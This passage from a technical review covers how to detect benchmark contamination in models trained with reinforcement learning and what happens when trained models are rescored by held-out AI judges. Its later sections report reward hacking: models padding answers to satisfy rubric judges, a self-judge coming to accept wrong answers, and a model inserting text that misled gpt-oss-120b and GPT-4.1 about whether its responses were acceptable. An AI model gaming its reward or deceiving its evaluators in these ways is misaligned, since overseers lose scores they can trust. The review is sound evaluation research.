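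with zeros added to the end of the shorter sequence. A high score counts as evidence of contamination. For example, suppose that the first answer has entropies 0, 0.7, 0, 0.7. A second answer with the same pattern scores 1, and one with 0.7, 0, 0, 0.7 scores 0.5.

The formula compares the answers position by position and does not take the words into account. In this example, if the second answer were identical to the first except for an added zero-entropy token at the start, the score would fall from 1 to 0. The effect should be milder in real answers, which are longer and less regular, but a different introduction could still hide a repeated argument.

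The first answer is essential to the test. When Tao and colleagues left it out and asked only for an unconventional approach, detection fell to near chance. The exact wording of the request mattered little. On the 2025 AIME problems, the original instruction and five paraphrases gave results between 0.70 and 0.76 on the scale explained below.

### RL-MIA

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark, RL-MIA, from deliberately contaminated training sets so that they could test detectors on models whose training prompts they knew. They mixed 15 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and 15 from 2025, into about 46,000 other mathematics problems. They also added 50 test puzzles to each of two smaller sets of logic puzzles, Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out which characters are lying, and SAT, in which the solver finds true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The training data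 contained each added item two or three times. After training, a detector has to distinguish the added items from an equal number that the team held back.

The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen training prompt a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

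| Detector | What it measures | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Likelihood of the answer | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | Likelihood of its least likely tokens | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | The same, normalised | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Recall | Change in likelihood when unrelated text comes first | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD | Similarity of wording across sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.50 |
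| Entropy-Temp | Similarity of entropy across sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | Similarity of entropy with and without unrelated text | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | Similarity of entropy after a request for a different answer | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on the individual tasks. Entropy-Noise scored higher on SAT with Qwen, at 0.77, but scored 0.45 on SAT with DeepSeek. The samples are small, with only 30 problems for each AIME result, and Self-Critique's 95% interval for SAT with Qwen runs from 0.56 to 0.76.

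Earlier exposure to a benchmark also weakens the test. When Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on half of GSM8K's test set, much of which had probably already leaked into pretraining, Self-Critique's AUC was only 0.59. It rose to 0.88 on the 10% of problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Old public benchmarks, where contamination is most likely, are therefore among the hardest to test.

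The method has some reach beyond checkable answers. On Llama models trained with preference data from UltraFeedback, its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.70.

However, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the main result. They trained their own models on RL-MIA's logic puzzles and measured an AUC between 0.43 and 0.54 for Self-Critique, compared with the 0.63 to 0.67 that Tao and colleagues had found. Differences in training may explain the gap, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would not know which result to expect.

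The paper's own detector, Min-kNN Distance, uses only sampled answers. For each answer to a prompt, it finds the distance to the most similar other answer, measured as the share of characters or tokens that would have to change. It then averages the smallest of these distances, and a low average suggests that the prompt was in the training set. Looking at nearest neighbours makes sense because training usually left two to four common solution patterns for a prompt, not one. The detector's AUC averaged 0.70 over eight models and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

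### What an AUC of 0.70 is worth

An AUC of 0.70 is too low to show that a particular prompt was in the training data. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts were in the training data, and that the tester sets the threshold so that 5% of clean prompts raise a false alarm. The 900 clean prompts then produce 45 false alarms, regardless of the AUC.

| AUC | Training prompts caught, of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
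|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.70 | 18 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 32 | 42% |
| 0.90 | 57 | 56% |

At 0.70, most flags are wrong and the test misses most contaminated prompts. 79% of the flags would be correct if half of the benchmark had been in the training data, but the tester rarely knows in advance how much of it was.

The same detector can be much more useful for judging a whole benchmark, because errors on individual prompts average out. If a detector has no real signal, its measured AUC between m suspect prompts and n clean ones varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

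$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 30 prompts in each group, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.075, so an AUC of 0.70 is 2.7 standard errors from chance. With 500 in each group, the standard error is 0.018, and an AUC of 0.70 is 11 standard errors from chance. But if only a tenth of the 500 suspect prompts were in the training data, the expected AUC falls to 0.52, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

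Testing more prompts does not help when the suspect and clean sets differ in some way other than whether the model was trained on them. For four publicly released models, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts from the models' training sets with problems from other sources, including hard competitions. Perplexity, which should be nearly useless after reinforcement learning, had an average AUC of 0.67. On the four models trained on RL-MIA's puzzles, where both sets came from the same source, it fell to 0.53. The detectors were therefore probably responding partly to differences between the collections of problems in the released-model tests. Min-kNN Distance fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which is better evidence that it responds to training.

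### Looking inside the layers

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for contamination in these representations instead of in the model's answers. For every question tested, GPT-4o-mini writes similar questions with different numbers. It then blanks out the same kind of information in all of them, such as the 1 in a geometry problem that begins with "AB = 1", and rewords the incomplete versions. LaRA takes three measurements at every layer.

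Sensitivity to perturbation is the distance that the question's representation moves when the information disappears, compared with the movement for the similar questions:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S_0 - \mathrm{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_K)}{\mathrm{std}(S_1,\dots,S_K)}$$

S₀ is the movement for the original question, and S₁ to S_K are the movements for the similar ones. If the original moves by 14 units and the others by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the original's sensitivity is (14 − 10) / 2 = 2. Removing a detail should cause a larger movement if the question was memorised.

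Directional collapse is the cosine between the original question's movement and the average movement of the similar questions. Rigidity is measured by the spread of the reworded versions' representations. An unusually small spread means the model treats the versions as nearly the same text. LaRA standardises each measurement against known clean prompts, reverses the sign of the spread so that rigid questions score higher, and averages over all layers.

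Gwak and colleagues tested three released models, using 30 problems from each model's training data and 30 from AIME 2026.

| Detector | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| CDD | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
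| LaRA with Self-Critique | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

LaRA was clearly useful on LIMR, where it caught 46% of the training problems at a 5% false-alarm rate. Perplexity and Self-Critique did better than LaRA on Eurus, and none of the methods worked on Olmo. With 30 clean problems, a 5% rate amounts to one or two false alarms, so the share of training problems caught is very uncertain. For example, LaRA caught 19% on Eurus, with an interval from 3% to 44%.

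The two groups of problems also differed in difficulty, so a detector that only distinguished easier problems from harder ones would have done well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Eurus's starting model, solved 8 of the 30 Eurus training problems within five attempts but only 1 of the 30 from AIME 2026. For LIMR's problems, the counts were 6 and 0.

Gwak and colleagues therefore made the comparison fairer by training the models further and drawing both groups from the same set of logic puzzles. LaRA scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on LIMR and between 0.62 and 0.72 on Eurus, so difficulty alone cannot explain the results.

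It is less clear how to interpret the measurements. LaRA's score treats stronger alignment as a sign of contamination, but the paper's layer analysis shows markedly weaker alignment for LIMR's training problems throughout the network. Reworded versions of these problems also became more spread out as training continued, the opposite of rigidity. If the direction of these changes varies between models, a tester needs some known training prompts to determine which direction indicates contamination.

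### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A more direct test is possible with access to the model from before reinforcement learning. DIBA, a method by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, samples eight answers to a prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and eight from the model after it. It measures how often each version is right and how much the token probabilities changed between them. A classifier trained on prompts known to be inside or outside the training set then uses these measurements to predict whether the prompt was in it.

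DIBA's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84 on Qwen models trained on MATH problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 7% to 15% of training prompts, several times what normally distributed scores would give at those AUCs. But the evaluation used only 508 prompts, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate is less than one prompt, and the real rate could be higher. Training was also intensive, with up to 60 passes through the data. Detection was near chance early in training and improved as the models' scores on training and held-out prompts diverged.

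The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94 on problems where training changed the success rate, but only between 0.49 and 0.55 on problems that both versions always solved. This is because, under GRPO, all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward, so the prompt has almost no effect on the model. Missing the already-solved problems matters little when judging a benchmark score, since training on them could not have raised the score.

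Most false alarms involved fairly easy prompts that the model had improved on without being trained on them. Template overlap could cause many false alarms like these, because training on similar prompts can improve a model on the whole benchmark.

The tests differ considerably in what they require.

| Test | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | Sampled answers | Clean prompts to set a threshold |
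| Self-Critique | Answers and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Clean prompts to set a threshold |
| LaRA | Weights | Clean prompts and a language model to write variants |
| DIBA | Weights | The earlier version, an answer checker, and labelled training and clean prompts |

For Self-Critique, the three most likely tokens at each position are nearly enough to estimate entropy, so some commercial interfaces would suffice. DIBA's requirements are hard for an outside tester to meet. The tester can train the classifier on another model whose training data are known, which worked fairly well across model sizes but much less well when the two models had been trained with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. DIBA also needs an answer checker, which rules out most creative writing and open-ended chat.

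### Whether later training erases the traces

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors at successive stages of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, then applied GRPO on other questions. The best detector, LiRA, compares the model's likelihoods with those of a reference model. During GRPO, its average AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.80, and the AUC of plain likelihood fell from 0.75 to 0.61. After 156 steps of GRPO, the detectors that used likelihood without a reference model performed close to chance.

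The benefit of contamination faded more slowly. The contaminated model led a clean one by 8.8 points before GRPO and by 5.0 points after both had gone through it. Further ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination.

The likely cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. The AUC of plain likelihood fell by 14 percentage points with clipping, but by only 2 without it. According to the paper, clipping changes which correct answers influence the updates, so the model's confidence rises more on unfamiliar questions than on memorised ones, closing the gap that detectors rely on.

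A developer could also contaminate a model at the end of its training. When the researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on test questions with full worked solutions, no detector's average AUC exceeded 0.66 on any of them, even though one model's average score had risen from 48 to 60. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark that was left out of the fine-tuning.

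These traces all came from training models to imitate worked answers. When the researchers instead put test questions into a short GRPO run, scores were not clearly different from those after training on clean questions. It is not known whether traces of a longer GRPO run would survive further training. The fading of likelihood signals is weak evidence about what would happen to the repeated solution patterns that Min-kNN Distance is meant to detect.

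### Image generators

None of these studies tested an image generator. Liu, Zhang and colleagues came closest by applying DIBA to a model that reads geometry diagrams and answers in text. The AUC was again about 0.7, but the share of training prompts detected at the strictest threshold fell to a few percent or less. They also cite SecMI, which tests for training pictures in image generators by measuring the model's errors as it removes noise step by step. SecMI needs a specific picture to check, but reinforcement learning on a prompt doesn't supply one.

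Min-kNN Distance would be the easiest method to adapt, by generating several images for a prompt and measuring how similar they are. GenEval would be a difficult case because its prompts are so uniform that a generator trained on the same templates might lose variety on all 553, including those missing from its training set. The result would also reveal little about whether a model was trained against the benchmark's scorer. Flow-GRPO's model, trained without the exact test prompts, should pass an ideal test for prompt contamination even though its reward came from GenEval's scorer.

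## Experiments that rescore language models with a different judge

When a model has been trained against a benchmark's scorer, researchers can have a different judge regrade its outputs. In the usual experiment, they keep the prompts and grading criteria fixed, train a model against one judge, and save copies of it at intervals. The training judge and a reference judge then grade each copy's answers, so any difference between their scores comes from the judges. Chen and colleagues surveyed 90 studies of self-improving AI systems and found only 10 that reported both kinds of score for the same rounds of training.

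### Measuring the disagreement

Many of these experiments grade answers with rubrics, which are prompt-specific lists of criteria such as "names the main side effect". The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share of criteria met, often weighted by importance.

*Rubric Dropout* tracks two measures of disagreement. The gap is the training judge's score (the proxy score) minus the reference judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge credits eight, and the reference judge credits five, including one that the training judge rejected. The scores are 80% and 50%, so the gap is 30 points. The training judge credited four criteria that the reference judge rejected, so the overclaim fraction is 40%. The gap is smaller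 because the criterion that only the reference judge credited offsets one of those four.

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores at any one time is hard to interpret, because a fixed bias in either judge can create a gap, though it cannot make the gap widen during training. For example, if the training judge always adds 20 points and the reference judge always subtracts 5, their scores will differ by 25 points throughout training.

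Fixed error rates cannot make the curves move in opposite directions either. If a judge credits a share f of the unmet criteria and misses a share m of the met ones, and the true score is T, the judge's score is

$$S = T(1-m) + (1-T)f = f + T(1-m-f)$$

S rises and falls with T as long as f and m add up to less than one. If the proxy score rises while the reference score falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed during training. The curves alone do not show which judge's. For example, a reference judge that penalizes length would give lower scores to answers of the same quality as training made them longer.

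### Self-play against a hidden answer key

An exact answer key removes this ambiguity. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K's school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The self-play result that Chen and colleagues cite comes from this study.

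The judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. At those rates, the final pass rate would have been about 0.71, but after training the judge accepted about 91% of wrong answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, so padding does not explain why it accepted them. In a control that rewarded exact matches with the answer key, the judge's overestimate of accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

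Zhou also had other models judge the same wrong answers. The table shows the most conservative of the three runs. The last column is each judge's increase divided by the training judge's increase, a rough measure of how much of the training judge's new error each one shared.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Increase relative to the training judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 100% |
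| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 35% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% | 45% |

The other Qwen models shared most of the new error, and models from other families shared less of it. But even a panel that required three families to agree accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and training directly against the panel did not solve the problem.

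When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and compare, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a question with one right answer, so it does not carry over to creative writing.

The 0.74 gap between pass rate and accuracy comes from a deliberately difficult setting. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep the share of wrong answers high. That share is the largest the gap can be, because a judge can at most accept every answer. With reasoning allowed, models that started at 76% to 88% accuracy ended with gaps of only 0.09 to 0.13.

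### Rubric training with a panel as the reference

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so studies of them use stronger models as the reference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which received the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges.

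The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. The measure is conservative because only unanimous rejections count as errors.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
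|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores rose together.

The judges differed less when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on a separate set of answers. On a 100-point accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members. The two judges thus differed by four to six points on ordinary answers, but produced very different results under optimisation.

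The size of the model being trained had little effect on the exploitation rate. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, though.

The exploitation rate can rise without the model finding more ways to fool the judge, because once real improvements become scarce, errors make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. HealthBench, an external benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, gives better evidence that quality suffered. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. Each configuration was trained only once, so some of the difference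 could be due to chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. GPT-5.4 described each failure in a sentence, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano classified the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the training judge credited an answer that met only part of the criterion. For instance, a judge might pass an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion asks for the dose and a warning. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so the two judges seem to have the same weaknesses.

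A reference panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of the run, so it could not be used to tell that the runs with GPT-4o-mini had gone on too long.

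### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel members preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

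The rubrics are the likely cause, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something and less than 9% rewards avoiding errors or unwanted material. A model can therefore raise its score more by adding facts, disclaimers and headings than by checking its existing text. The medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and to 4.1 times with GPT-4o-mini.

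However, the comparison without rubrics was not neutral, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics encourage. The result shows that the two standards conflict, but only a comparison by doctors or patients could establish which is closer to what people want.

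### How the gap varies with the size of the model

*Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, and tested the trained models on benchmarks outside the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard widened from 29 to 44 points during training. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

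The table gives averages for the last third of training. Its proxy scores are the sum of the reference score and the gap.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proxy score | Reference score | Gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7 billion | 66.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4 billion | 70.1 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 8 billion | 68.5 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
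| ResearchQA | 1.7 billion | 82.5 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| ResearchQA | 4 billion | 88.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| ResearchQA | 8 billion | 87.6 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |

The training judge scored all three models within six points of each other on both benchmarks and rated the 4-billion-parameter model slightly above the larger one. The reference judge's scores showed clear differences between the models. After this much training, the training judge's score is nearly useless for comparing them.

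Here the gap shrinks as models grow, whereas the exploitation rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' study barely changed with size. The two results are compatible because the exploitation rate covers only new credits, while the gap covers all criteria. A larger model really meets more of those criteria, which leaves fewer to overclaim.

In *Rubric Dropout*, almost all the disagreements were over criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected. At the end of the main runs, the training judge rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the reference judge credited. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science prompts every one ran to the length limit. A change in the reference judge's standards is therefore unlikely to explain the divergence.

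The method that gives the paper its name ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. It drops the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, which keeps their rewards comparable. Removing about half of the criteria at each step raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late reference score from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA and from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench-Hard. The gap narrowed by 7.7 and 1.9 points, respectively. Peak scores changed much less, so the method mainly slows the later decline.

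### When the held-out judge is fooled too

If the proxy score rises while the reference score falls, something has gone wrong. But both scores can also rise while the answers become useless.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference. They had it score answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues then used the judges to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

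Models trained with the immediate-scoring judges followed the usual pattern. Most eventually got the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b, and their gpt-oss-120b scores climbed steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

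Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of one model in this second group, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it no longer did what users asked, even though the usual reading of the two curves would be that the group had improved. Its outputs contained text that misled the judge about whether the response was acceptable, and the same strategy appeared throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

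The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, which has different prompts and uses GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The same Llama model scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 86.8% for o3 on hard prompts.

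This result is the strongest reason not to rely on a single held-out judge. GPT-4.1's scores were almost meaningless, even though it had taken no part in the training, the prompts were new and the grading format was different. A person reading a few of the outputs would have noticed the problem.

It is less clear how often this would happen. The two models based on Qwen did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the published results do not show whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. The similarity between the judges also seems to have mattered. When Liu, Yu and colleagues taught the training judges to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b, the resulting models no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b, and the two scores diverged, as they usually do.

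### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge's preferences can also reach a model through its training examples. Developers often fine-tune a small student model on answers written by a larger one, and the student picks up the larger model's style. If the larger model or a related one later acts as the judge, it may favour the student's answers for their style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

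In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which both compare pairs of answers.

Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For two large models i and j, the preference leakage score is

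$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{WR(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where A_i is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), and A_j is the corresponding average for the other student. Suppose that each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. Each average is 50%, and 60% exceeds that by a fifth, so the score is 20%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
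|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in both pairs that include Gemini and almost absent in the third, GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges may still have favored their own students, because the formula measures how much two judges disagree, and any preference they share cancels out. If both gave higher scores to the same style, a student that learned it from either one would benefit equally from both.

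Li and colleagues instead compared the judge with people. They collected human-labelled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, and used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points. This is better evidence of bias than rescoring with a second model, because it does not depend on the second model's preferences.

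The leakage score was lower when the teacher and judge were less closely related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, it was 23.6% when the teacher and judge were the same model. When the students learned from a model that had trained on the judge's answers, the score was 19% to 22%. With a different judge from the same series, such as GPT-4-turbo for a student of GPT-4o, it was 8.9%. With judges from older series by the same companies, it was 2.8%.

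Much of the preference came from style and format. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so a judge can favour a student without identifying it.

The training method mattered even more. The 23.6% score comes from students that imitated the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when students were trained with DPO on the teacher's choices between other models' answers. Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. DPO is closer to it than imitation is, since in both cases the judge rates answers that it did not write, but reinforcement learning usually searches much longer for answers that the judge rates highly.

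### Whether sharing a model family matters

Other results suggest that belonging to the same family has little effect on a measured gain. Wang, Du and colleagues (see the theory section) found a small preference for a reward model's own family, which did not grow under optimisation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, OpenAI had made the two training judges and also GPT-5.4, a member of the panel. Yet when no rubric was used, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all rated the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as giving worse answers than the original.

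In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved a research agent by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's weights. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 rewrote the instructions, and smaller GPT-5 models scored the quality of its reports' citations. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimisation, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain persisted when a judge from outside the OpenAI family scored the reports.

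Lumer and colleagues attribute the larger inflation in this study to picking the best instructions on a small sample with a noisy judge. On the 24 validation tasks used to pick them, the gain was 0.202, more than twice as large as on the new topics. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of memorised answers to training questions, but these answers earned no extra reward even on those questions, so they do not appear to explain the difference.

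Zhou's results suggest the opposite, since the Qwen judges shared more of the training judge's new error than the Llama or Gemma judges did. Chen and colleagues also describe a system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that was evaluated by a panel including its own grader. The system's theorem prover outscored a version designed by people with that grader included, but scored lower without it (4.03 versus 4.08).

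The important factor seems to be whether a judge shares the specific errors that training exploited. Having the same developer makes this more likely, but Gemma also accepted far more of Zhou's wrong answers after training.

### Equally accurate reward models with opposite results

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs may not predict how a model trained with it will behave, though developers often choose training judges by that accuracy. In the reasoning-judge study, agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 87.8 on a 100-point scale for a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning and 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the models trained with them behaved very differently.

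In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an even closer match. They compared two reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers.

| Accuracy on | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Qwen3-8B was then trained under the same conditions with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

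Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind the verdicts. A reward model may correctly prefer a kind, helpful answer but give the answer's bullet points as the reason. A model trained against it then learns to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons matched. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The other two benchmarks showed similar differences.

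They also define a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which the reward model gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. Across their reward models, fidelity correlated with the trained model's average performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this contrast depends on one reward model, RRM-32B. For the six others whose results the paper lists, accuracy correlates with performance at about 0.65 to 0.81 and fidelity at about 0.81 to 0.92. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but its advantage is smaller and based on very few models.

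Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40% to 47%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%.

The model trained with this last reward model had the highest average, 61.7. But its entire gain over the original Qwen3-8B came from three benchmarks that use language models as judges, including a rise from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard-V2. Its scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the five benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Some of the gain may be a real improvement in conversation, which those five benchmarks do not test, but Liu, Yu and colleagues' deceptive models also did very well on Arena-Hard-V2.

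## Image generators scored by reward models they were not trained on

The model that gained 32 points on GenEval with Flow-GRPO was trained on GenEval's own scorer. Researchers can check how much of such a gain is real by evaluating the generator with other prompts, other scorers, or both. Plenty of image scorers are available, but many are built from the same few preference datasets and image encoders, and nearly all grade one image at a time.

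### What removing the test prompts achieves

Liu and colleagues generated Flow-GRPO's training prompts with GenEval's official scripts and weighted the mix towards the tasks on which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was weakest. They included seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every two-object prompt, and no single-object prompts.

Removing the test prompts from this set, along with versions that only swap the two objects, stops the model from learning one composition that happens to pass for one test prompt. But the remaining training prompts are still similar to the test prompts. The counting template allows only 240 prompts (80 objects and three numbers), and 80 of them are in the test, so a model tested on four giraffes may well have trained on two giraffes and on three. Training and testing also use the same scorer.

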